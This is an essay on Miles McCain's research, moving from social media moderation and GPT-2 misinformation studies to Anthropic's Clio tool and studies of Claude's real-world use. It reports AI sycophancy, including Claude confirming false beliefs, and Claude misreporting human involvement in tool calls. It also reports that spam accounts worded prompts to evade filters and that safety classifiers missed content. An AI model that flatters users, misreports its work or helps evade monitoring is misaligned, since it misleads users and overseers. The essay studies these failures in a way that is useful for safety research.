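# Miles McCain on studying AI's effects on society through real-world use

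## McCain's work on social media, privacy and investigations before Anthropic

Miles McCain is a research engineer on the Societal Impacts team at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, according to The Verge's profile of the team, *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that the team studies how AI affects people "both individually and collectively". Much of the evidence for that comes from usage data, an AI company's records of what people ask its system and what the system answers. McCain built Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across many Claude conversations without people reading them.

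McCain has published little alone. The public record is a few interviews, a recorded team discussion, posts on the personal site miles.land, and co-written papers. A co-written paper represents all its authors, so it is weaker evidence of McCain's own views than an interview. Anthropic's announcements give the company's position.

Before joining Anthropic, McCain was an undergraduate at Stanford University and spent much of that time studying internet companies from the outside. That work raised questions about who holds the data, who may look at it, and what an outsider can conclude without it. The same questions apply to AI companies, though McCain now works inside one.

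### Studying platforms from outside

The Stanford Internet Observatory, part of the university's Cyber Policy Center, investigated abuse of online services, such as influence campaigns, election rumours and the spread of child abuse imagery. This is platform research, the study of behaviour, abuse and moderation on social media, often by outsiders with partial access to data. Renée DiResta describes a typical case in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*. In August 2022 the observatory and Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, published a report on pro-Western influence operations linked to the Pentagon. The report covered well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had already taken down for breaking their rules on manipulation.

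McCain joined the Stanford Internet Observatory in October 2020 as a technical research assistant. On the *Stanford Internet Observatory* page of a personal website, McCain describes building systems that processed more than 250 million events a day and software that matched images against known abuse material. McCain also reverse engineered Gettr, a social network popular on the American far right, to build GoGettr, a library for archiving and monitoring the network. McCain wrote similar tools for two other networks, Gab and Dissenter.

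Tools of that kind record what a platform displays, but not what its moderators did. If a false post carries no warning, an outsider cannot tell whether a moderator read it and let it stand or nobody ever reviewed it. Companies publish transparency reports, but these mostly give totals for the content they acted on, without counting the content they might have acted on. Some platforms' terms of service also restrict automated collection.

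### How platforms labelled election posts in 2020

Bradshaw, Grossman and McCain (2023), in *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election*, avoided part of this problem by studying an unusual set of posts that they knew the companies had looked at. The posts came from the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of the Stanford observatory, Graphika, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Between 3 September and 19 November 2020, a team of 97 people worked in shifts, spending much of the time reading through lists of public groups and accounts by hand. When they found a misleading claim about the election, they opened a ticket in Jira, a work-tracking program, and attached example posts. A manager then alerted the relevant platforms, whose staff confirmed receipt and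 typically replied that they were looking into it.

From 557 tickets, the researchers kept only posts that were still online, because they often could not tell whether the company or the user had removed a missing post. They then kept claims with at least five live posts on a single platform. Only Facebook and Twitter had enough of these claims, 111 in all, and the researchers dropped 33 that were too vague to count as one claim. That left 78 claims and 1,035 posts, 603 on Twitter and 432 on Facebook. A script took a screenshot of each post and recorded whether it carried a warning label. The script was wrong 3.5% of the time, and at least one researcher checked every screenshot.

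A platform counted as consistent on a claim only if it had labelled every post making that claim, or none of them. Facebook was consistent on 69% of claims and Twitter on 70%. The authors took no position on whether the platforms should have labelled all of the posts.

It is a strict test, and a slightly odd one. A claim with 136 posts has many more chances to produce an exception than a claim with five, so the headline percentages depend partly on how many examples the Partnership happened to collect. The inconsistent cases range from near-uniform treatment to something close to a coin toss, as this selection from Bradshaw and colleagues' data shows:

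| Misleading claim | Platform | Posts | Labelled | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A postmaster forced staff to backdate ballots | Twitter | 136 | 1 | None |
| Wisconsin had more votes than registered voters | Facebook | 55 | 54 | None |
| Michigan "found" 138,000 votes, all for Biden | Facebook | 5 | 3 | None |
| The same Michigan claim | Twitter | 10 | 4 | None |
| Officials made Arizona voters use Sharpie pens to spoil their ballots | Twitter | 14 | 5 | The word "SharpieGate", or a verified account |
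| Benford's law, a rule about digits, proves fraud | Facebook | 64 | 6 | All labelled posts shared one link |

There were 25 such cases, counting each platform separately. In seven, the authors found a plausible pattern, but none matched the platform's stated policy. Twitter seemed to be relying on keywords. It labeled tweets about a supposed CIA vote-hacking scheme if they contained both "Hammer" and "Scorecard", but not if they contained only one of the two. It also labeled a video when it was embedded in a tweet, but not when it was linked.

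The other 18 cases looked arbitrary. After Twitter restricted a tweet in which Donald Trump alleged that opponents were stealing the election, supporters reposted it word for word, most of them within the same ten minutes. Twitter labelled only some of the copies. One Facebook post contained two almost identical images of a fake antifa flyer, and Facebook marked only one as false.

The authors were most confident in their finding about verified accounts. Twitter was 22% more likely to label a post from a verified user, while Facebook showed no such difference. Language, links, images and video made no detectable difference on either platform, but 93% of the posts were in English, so there was little data on other languages.

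"Arbitrary" here means only that nothing the public could see explained the difference. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest several possible explanations. Different moderators may have reviewed the posts and disagreed. Twitter may have had an unpublished rule setting a lower bar for verified users, whose posts travel further. Users might have reported some posts more than others, and the platforms might have weighed private information about the accounts. Each company presumably had records that bore on these questions, but the researchers could only list the possibilities, even with a better dataset than most outsiders get.

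Other limits follow from how the Partnership worked. Its analysts had better search tools for Facebook and Twitter than for most other services, and they collected examples of each claim without trying to find every instance. Because the study left out deleted posts, it does not cover removals and suspensions, the heaviest measures a platform can take. The Stanford authors also belonged to an institution that had helped refer the posts, which they describe in an appendix.

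McCain and the co-authors end the paper by asking platforms to give researchers access to removed and labelled content, for example through the interfaces they already offer to programmers, so that more people can study moderation. In a short summary of the study in *More research*, on a personal site, McCain calls moderation decisions important to public debate, especially during elections, and repeats the paper's questions but not its request. In a later article carried by ArcaMax, about swarms of AI-run accounts that imitate public opinion, the author calls regulation giving researchers access to platform data a first step.

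### Machine-written news in 2019 and 2020

McCain's first published work on AI came earlier and used a different method, survey experiments. With Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, McCain tested whether a propagandist could use the text generator GPT-2 to mass-produce believable news. OpenAI, which built GPT-2, had at first released only weaker versions for fear of misuse.

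They described the first experiment in *Not Your Father's Bots*, an article for Foreign Affairs that the magazine Majalla reposted. They imagined a human writing the opening of a false story and a machine writing the rest. To imitate this, they gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and picked the three most convincing. About 500 people each read either one of these or the real article. Of those who read the original, 83% found it credible, compared with between 58% and 72% for the three synthetic versions. Roughly a quarter of the original's readers said they would share it on social media, and the figures for the synthetic versions were similar.

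The selection was meant to remove stories with obvious mistakes, as a real propagandist would, but it missed some. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the journal paper that followed, gives as examples of the screened errors a congressman chairing a committee that does not exist and "DPRK" explained as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in texts that respondents read. Most readers of those texts still rated them credible, which suggests that they were judging tone more than content. Respondents rated the story's credibility but were not asked whether a machine had written it, so the experiment measured plausibility more directly than detection. Over half of the respondents, who were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, had a college degree, compared with about a third of the American public.

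In the full paper, *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) compared three sizes of GPT-2 and added a test of partisanship. The smallest model's stories did worse than the Times article, while those from the two larger models did about as well, and in one case better. The partisanship test used immigration stories from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. People saw the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version labeled as AI-produced. Readers believed stories that suited their politics, even when no outlet was named, but none of the stories changed their views on immigration. In a plain-language summary, Kreps and colleagues wrote that sounding credible is not the same as persuading, at least on the topics they had tested.

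Kreps and McCain's commentary for a wider public was more alarmed. In Foreign Affairs, they warned that people might discount everything they read, or believe it and become vulnerable to fast, cheap foreign influence. In *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a 2020 piece for Brookings, they worried less about people changing their minds than about so much junk that citizens would stop listening.

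Later evidence fits the cautious version better. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes research on a real propaganda site that had started using AI. The range of topics on the site nearly doubled. When 880 American adults read its articles on the war in Ukraine from before and after the change, the researchers found no significant difference in how much readers agreed or how credible they found the site.

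*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* is the closest thing to a test of the fear that trust would collapse. In this field experiment, reminding readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones slightly lowered their trust in news, including the newspaper itself. But their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards, and five months later fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Trust did not collapse, but the experiment covered only images and readers of one established paper, so it would be rash to generalise much.

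This project, too, depended on a company's cooperation. OpenAI gave the researchers early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and the third author, Miles Brundage, worked there. Kreps and McCain also wrote the section on human perception in OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2. The project's surveys measured how readers reacted to text the researchers had generated and selected, not what people were using GPT-2 for.

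### Privacy and investigations

In 2019 McCain and Igor Barakaiev started PrivacySpy, a website that grades companies' privacy policies on a ten-point scale against a fixed rubric. The site is built on the assumption that most people will never read those policies, and its maintainers add that "we shouldn't just trust that products are treating our data right". The grades and the software behind them are public. The grades can cover only what a company promises, because outsiders can't see how it actually handles data. Politiwatch, the non-profit behind the site, was McCain's own foundation, and the biography attached to the Brookings piece describes McCain as an advocate of personal privacy, digital rights and government transparency. Privacy and transparency are harder to reconcile when the records worth opening are other people's conversations rather than government documents.

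McCain then worked on Apple's privacy engineering team in the summer of 2022 and on election security at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the following winter. The biographies that mention these jobs, such as the Brown Institute's *Miles McCain*, do not describe the work, so neither job is reliable evidence of McCain's later views.

McCain created Atlos with Noah Schechter, another Stanford student. It is a shared workspace for people who verify photographs and videos, typically of possible war crimes. Such groups had mostly used spreadsheets. According to Atlos's documentation, spreadsheets make it too easy to change data by accident, generally let every contributor edit everything, and have no proper place for the images that are the evidence. The investigative group Bellingcat adopted the platform for its work on civilian harm in Ukraine, and Atlos had 105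 users and well over 2,000 incidents according to an early report in the Brown Institute's *Atlos*. In its guide to the tool, Bellingcat passes on the developers' warning that the archive is not suitable as legal or forensic evidence. Because Atlos deals with material that witnesses have posted publicly, a second investigator can check the first one's conclusion against the same video.

McCain's most direct personal statement from these years about handling other people's data came from a dispute with Fizz, an anonymous social app popular with Stanford students. McCain and some friends tested the app's security and found that they could read and alter its database, including information that identified who had written supposedly anonymous posts. They reported the flaws privately and agreed to hold off publishing. Before Fizz acknowledged the flaws in a notice to its users, the company, by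 McCain's account, threatened the group with civil and criminal action unless they promised never to discuss what they had found. They refused, with free legal help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. McCain and two of the others told The Stanford Daily that threatening classmates with felony charges to cover up mistakes "isn't a good look".

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, McCain spoke about the episode and advised other researchers to work out their goal beforehand and whether it crossed an ethical line, to document everything, and to get a lawyer if threatened. McCain credited the outcome largely to the group's restraint, since they had been able to read their classmates' posts with names attached but had not saved or leaked any.

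## The case for observing real use, and how Clio does it

Before release, a company can test an AI system only against situations that its staff have thought of. Benchmarks score the system on a fixed set of questions, and in red teaming, people attack it to find its failures. But a general-purpose chatbot has no finite list of uses to test. Observing real use matters because users will find uses and failures that no tester predicted.

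Anthropic's Societal Impacts team ran into this limit in 2023. Around Claude's launch, the team relied on tests and tried to guess how people would use it. Soon thousands and then millions of people were using Claude in ways the team could not measure, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a December 2025 article in The Verge. McCain told The Verge that AI systems "exist in the context of their deployments", and that the team had therefore spent the past year studying how people interact with Claude. This is McCain's clearest personal statement of why to study real use, though McCain did not say that tests matter less.

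Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write in *Clio* that tests before release "can only test for issues we think to look for". This argument for observing real use is strongest for harms that appear only across many conversations. Suppose hundreds of accounts each ask for one harmless-looking piece of text as part of a spam operation. A tester who examined any one request would rightly pass it, and only someone looking across the accounts could see the abuse.

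AI companies already hold the records needed for this, and Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why the companies had published so little from them. Users share sensitive personal and business information. Human reviewers would find the work repetitive and sometimes distressing, and could never keep up with millions of messages a day. Companies also do not want competitors to learn about their users.

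McCain discussed Clio with Alex Tamkin, Esin Durmus and the team's leader, Deep Ganguli, in a video released in December 2024. Willison (2024) quotes two passages from the video in *Clio*, a blog post about the launch, but doesn't name the speakers, so the passages are better evidence of the team's view than of McCain's. In one, a speaker suggests checking whether Claude gives equally useful web development advice in English and Spanish. In the other, a speaker describes finding topics on which Claude refuses too often, then hiring people to write new training examples on those topics instead of training on users' conversations.

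### One conversation's path through Clio

Tamkin proposed Clio and built the first prototype with Ganguli. According to the paper's contribution note, McCain built the scalable system, ran most of the experiments, led the discussions with civil society organisations, and made "deep contributions" to the design, analysis and writing. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

An invented example shows how Clio works. Rosa Lind runs a bakery in a small village. She asks Claude to help her write to her landlord, Mr Hale, who has refused to fix a leaking roof.

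Clio begins with a random sample of conversations. If analysts sample conversations directly, Rosa's has the same chance of selection as any other. But if they sample Claude's individual replies and then remove duplicate conversations, longer ones are more likely to be selected. Analysts can also narrow the sample by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. Anthropic describes research runs in 2026 that each drew about 250,000 conversations. The processing takes place in a restricted environment that only a few authorised staff can access.

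Clio then answers a set of questions about each conversation, called facets. Some, such as the number of turns, need only a count, while others need a model to read the text. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, to describe what the user wanted in at most two sentences. Its instructions were to leave out personal details and all proper nouns, but to be specific about harmful topics. Rosa's conversation might become "The user asked for help writing a letter to a landlord about repairs to business premises." Her name, the village and Mr Hale should all be gone.

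Clio then groups similar summaries. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts the summaries into *k* clusters. It picks *k* central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Anthropic does not publish *k*, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

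K-means assigns every summary to a cluster, so Rosa's will be grouped with summaries of other letters to landlords even if her problem is unusual. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Willison says the goal is at least 1,000 users per cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, uses 50 conversations as an example threshold.

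A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original system, names each remaining cluster. It compares 50 random summaries from inside the cluster with 50 from just outside, so that the name describes what sets the cluster apart. It also has instructions to leave out private information. Rosa's cluster might be "Write letters to landlords about repairs and rent". As a last check, Claude scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that score below 3. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, and a score of 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

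A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It collects similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader headings, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a heading and renames the headings to fit their contents. This stage uses only cluster names and descriptions, which takes it a further step away from what Rosa wrote. Clio repeats the process until few enough headings remain, with each level smaller than the one below by the same ratio:

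(number of top clusters ÷ number of base clusters)^(1 ÷ (levels − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the ratio is (10 ÷ 1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters. Rosa's letter might fall under "Draft formal correspondence about property", which in turn might fall under "Assist with professional and personal writing".

Analysts see the result as a map or a tree, which they can colour by another facet, such as language. In a research run, they can see how common letters to landlords are, but they cannot open Rosa's letter. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries.

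### How well it worked in 2024

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects, which they attribute partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's reluctance to write or describe such material.

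These results are good, but the test was fairly easy because Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations. The manual checks are more convincing. Reviewers read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

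The authors tested privacy by tracking 5,000 conversations through the process. By Anthropic's scale, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below on that scale. A model did this grading too, although it had been 98% accurate on 1,237 examples prepared to test it. The authors found it difficult to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a result can reveal about any one person. They rely instead on several imperfect layers of protection, and acknowledge that these might fail together.

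### What a million conversations contained

The first large study covered one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, all from 17 to 24 October 2024. Willison lists the ten largest categories:

| Category | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Web and mobile app development | 10.4% |
| Content creation and communication | 9.2% |
| Academic research and writing | 7.2% |
| Education and career development | 7.1% |
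| Advanced AI and machine learning applications | 6.0% |
| Business strategy and operations | 5.7% |
| Language translation | 4.5% |
| DevOps (running software) and cloud infrastructure | 3.9% |
| Digital marketing and search engine optimisation | 3.7% |
| Data analysis and visualisation | 3.5% |

These ten categories cover only about 61% of the sample. Few people would have been surprised that programmers used Claude, but the smaller clusters were much harder to guess. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the tool, mentions dream interpretation, disaster preparedness, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry".

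Public datasets would have suggested a different mix of uses. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Coding was common there too, but so were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public dataset, more people were testing what models could or would do. Both datasets came from users of free research services, who may differ from the customers of a commercial product.

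To compare languages, the team used a separate sample of about 2.3 million conversations and looked for clusters in which a language appeared unusually often. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to concern ageing populations and elder care. Chinese was 4.4 times as common in a cluster about writing crime and mystery fiction as in the sample overall. If Chinese had made up 5% of the whole sample, it would have made up 22% of that cluster, but such writing could still have been a small share of all Chinese conversations. Clio can also split one activity among several clusters, and a similar cluster might have had a different mix of languages.

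### Spam accounts and unreliable safety filters

Safety teams usually set up tools to flag particular keywords or kinds of abuse they expect, as Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* explains. Anthropic calls this approach "top-down" and Clio's "bottom-up". For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy audit. The results of these runs can be linked back to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see them, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

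In late September 2024, Clio revealed a large cluster in which many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Wanting a website to rank higher on Google is legitimate, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the size of the cluster and the similarity of its requests exposed a network of accounts. The newsletter Platformer, quoted in the blog post *Clio* (2024), reported that the accounts had worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past the company's filters. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them.

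This is coordinated misuse, abuse spread over many accounts or conversations that may each look harmless alone. Using Clio, staff also found accounts that shared an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Clio compares meanings, so it caught several cases that software looking for matching strings of text would have missed. Anthropic later used the same techniques to investigate other malicious users.

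The spam case shows that observing real use can find abuse that the company's other systems had missed, but not how often it does. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the size of the network, and nobody knows how many similar networks Clio overlooked.

The team also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the models that automatically flag harmful conversations. Claude gave each of 500,000 conversations a "concern score" from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements revealed errors in the classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged only 60% of conversations. They also raised false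 alarms over job seekers' CVs, which contain personal information, and over the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

This compares one automated judgement with another, because the researchers treated Claude's scores as correct after finding that they closely tracked human ratings in 200 conversations. Claude may also have refused the user's request in conversations that the existing systems failed to flag. McCain told The Verge about being "pretty surprised" that the team could be so open about where those systems fell short.

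### What carries over from platform research

Some of this resembles McCain's earlier work on social media, though McCain does not make the comparison in The Verge's profile, and neither does the Clio paper. The paper instead compares Clio to Google Trends, which shows how popular different searches are. It also thanks Shelby Grossman, McCain's co-author on the 2023 study of election labels, for helpful discussions, but does not say what they discussed.

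The clearest similarity is that both kinds of research look across accounts. Individual messages in an influence campaign or a spam network can seem ordinary on their own. Researchers in both areas also tend to start from a pattern, such as a repeated claim or an oddly uniform cluster, and then examine the individual accounts.

In the months before the 2024 US election, Claude selected conversations related even loosely to American politics, Clio grouped them, and safety staff reviewed the clusters. McCain told The Verge that the Societal Impacts team built the infrastructure and ran periodic analyses, which the safety team used to set its priorities. Many clusters were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. The paper does not report a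 major disinformation operation.

The differences mostly concern access. Anyone could check the labelling study against the public posts it used, but the researchers could not see the platforms' reasons. At Anthropic, McCain's team could compare the classifiers' decisions with the conversations. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison because the conversations are private.

A model also does most of the reading, which people did themselves in the 2020 election project. Clio costs little to run, so analysts can look for patterns in ordinary use as well as in suspected abuse. But an analyst on the election project could reread a post before deciding what it meant, while someone using Clio for research sees only Claude's description of a group of conversations.

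### The reply from defenders of testing

Defenders of testing before release can answer that misuse can be observed only once it has begun. Claude had already been answering the spam accounts by the time Clio grouped them together. A company can tolerate some extra spam, but it can't tolerate helping a user with a biological weapon, because one success might be enough to cause a disaster. Clio is also poorly suited to such cases, since it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

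Testing before release still seems necessary. The paper calls it "crucial" and presents monitoring as a complement. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it tested the feature beforehand and then used Clio to look for problems the tests had missed.

Observation can also improve the tests. Clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of Claude Mythos Preview's preferences, according to the *Clio* entry in an index to Anthropic's 2026 report on the model. Anthropic also used Clio to study conversations from the model's external access programme, so some observation can happen while relatively few people have access. But past conversations can only show what people did with earlier models. For a new ability, such as operating a computer, someone still has to guess what could go wrong before the first users try it.

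## What conversation records can and cannot show about AI's effects

A conversation record shows what a user typed and what Claude answered, but it rarely shows whether the exchange helped the user. Much of the effect comes later, and nobody knows how the same person would have fared without Claude. Critics of usage data therefore question whether a record of use is evidence of an effect. The question is hardest to avoid with emotional support, because its purpose is to affect the person.

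### Emotional conversations in 2025

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), with McCain as the first of 15 authors, examined affective use, meaning conversations in which people turn to an AI system for emotional or psychological needs such as advice, support or companionship. The team began with 4,459,238 randomly sampled conversations from free and Pro accounts between 6 and 18 April 2025. They used Clio to remove requests for content such as stories and blog posts. Claude then sorted the remaining conversations into types such as counselling, coaching and companionship, and the team dropped any that fitted none. They included role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages.

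That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%, which the authors attribute to Claude's training to discourage it.

These percentages depend on which kinds of conversation the team chose to count. In a separate sample, Claude picked out the conversations that seemed emotionally significant to the user, and 86% of them fell into one of the study's categories. The rest often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry, which the team had left out as requests for information. The percentages might therefore leave out a frightened person asking about a symptom.

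The percentages are also shares of conversations, not of people. KQED cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about 10% of Americans used chatbots for advice or emotional support. The two figures are compatible. Someone who has 40 conversations about spreadsheets and one about a divorce would count toward Pew's 10%, but only 2.4% of that person's conversations are affective.

The team measured changes in tone in conversations with at least six user messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the first three and the last three user messages on a five-point scale, from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1), and the team compared the two scores. Suppose Rosa Lind, the invented baker whose landlord won't fix her roof, starts angry (−0.5) and ends by calmly settling the wording of her letter (0). Her conversation scores +0.5, even though her landlord still hasn't fixed the roof.

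On average, people ended coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports mixed results from the team's checks. Human raters labelled 100 conversations and agreed with Claude about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. The sentiment classifier was right about 92.4% of film reviews but only 67.6% of tweets, a harder test that included a neutral category. It was instructed to rate tone and ignore the subject, so it counts "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. Although this is a defensible way to measure tone, it is a poor guide to whether someone is all right. As the authors note, people also tend to describe a problem first and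 discuss it more neutrally later, so some of the improvement in tone may have had nothing to do with Claude's help.

McCain told Axios, in *How Claude became an emotional support bot*, that users' expressed sentiment often became more positive during these conversations. McCain said the team could not claim "lasting emotional benefits", but that "the absence of clear negative spirals is reassuring". The published study uses almost the same words, so this is the team's stated view as well as McCain's.

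The result is reassuring about whether Claude makes ordinary users feel worse over the course of a conversation, but much less so about the worst cases. The study left out extreme patterns of use and did not examine whether Claude reinforces delusions. A person might well sound happier with every message while Claude keeps confirming their delusion.

Eric Topol, a physician and researcher, told Axios that the field needs "large, rigorous trials that are of longer duration", because brief relief from anxiety or depression is not the goal. The 2025 study could not follow people over time because, to protect privacy, the researchers analyzed groups of conversations and did not track individuals. They concede that this makes emotional dependency hard to study. They checked that a few heavy users had not driven the results, and no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user. But a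 random sample can include a single conversation from someone who has hundreds, and that conversation would not show how the hundreds affect that person.

### What people do afterwards

In The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (December 2025), McCain acknowledged that researchers using Clio cannot see what people do with Claude's answers, so they have to "sort of guess" at the effect on society. He called this a "really important limitation" that makes some of the most important problems hard to study.

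McCain also said that the research would have to evolve as AI affects more people, including some who may not use it directly. Rosa's landlord, Mr Hale, could be one of them. He receives a letter that Claude helped write, and Anthropic has no record of how he reacts unless Rosa later tells Claude.

Some users do come back. Sharma, McCain and two colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for their paper *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They were studying disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

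A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the authors mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Letting Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person has that potential, even if the user would have reached the same conclusion alone. They counted disempowerment as *actualised* only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

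Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from the paper and from a press account of it, The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. The last column includes both moderate and severe cases.

| Type | What could go wrong | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|
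| Reality distortion | Claude confirms or encourages false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The authors estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion, assuming its users and answers resemble Claude's.

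Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualised disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because many people never return to report what happened, and some never realise that anything went wrong. This is plausible, but it holds only if the classifier also raises few false alarms. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because rating a moderate case as severe would still pass. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even occasional errors of that kind matter. Claude also had only the user's side of the story, so it could not check whether a supposedly manipulative partner really was manipulative.

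Among the conversations in the study that users had submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. According to The Decoder, approval fell below average when users had acted on Claude's scripts and advice, but stayed high when they had apparently acted on false beliefs. If people can approve of a conversation that is misleading them, a positive tone at the end is weak evidence that the conversation helped them.

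The share of submitted conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The authors do not know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

### Agents, whose actions appear in the record

AI agents, systems that use tools to take actions, leave fuller records than chatbots do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), with McCain as the first of 20 authors, drew on two kinds of records, one of them from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, the team could follow a piece of work from start to finish.

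Claude typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest stretches grew quickly. The length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Newer users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

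The study concludes that people change how they supervise Claude, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Testing before release could not have revealed this, since it depends on users getting used to the product. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who dislike letting an agent run alone quit long before their 750th session.

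The other source was a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take, from customers who build their own software on Claude. Claude classified 73% as having some human involvement and only 0.8% as irreversible. In this sample, the team could not link one action to the next or tell whether a cryptocurrency trade had really gone through, and they believed many apparent data thefts were security tests. A person might also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see it. But manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be lower than 73%.

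### Advice and sycophancy in 2026

Conversation records are most useful for answering questions about Claude's own behaviour. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with one million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in 37,657 of those the user asked what they should do in their personal life. McCain was one of the paper's 24 authors.

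Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked these conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality and accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Users also challenged Claude's answers most often when discussing relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of the others.

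The team used these patterns to write artificial relationship problems for training. They then tested new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things had changed between the two models, so the team does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

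The researchers could not measure whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. About 22% of users mentioned seeking support elsewhere, for example from family, friends or professionals. The rest may have had nobody else, or may not have mentioned it.

### How to read a cluster

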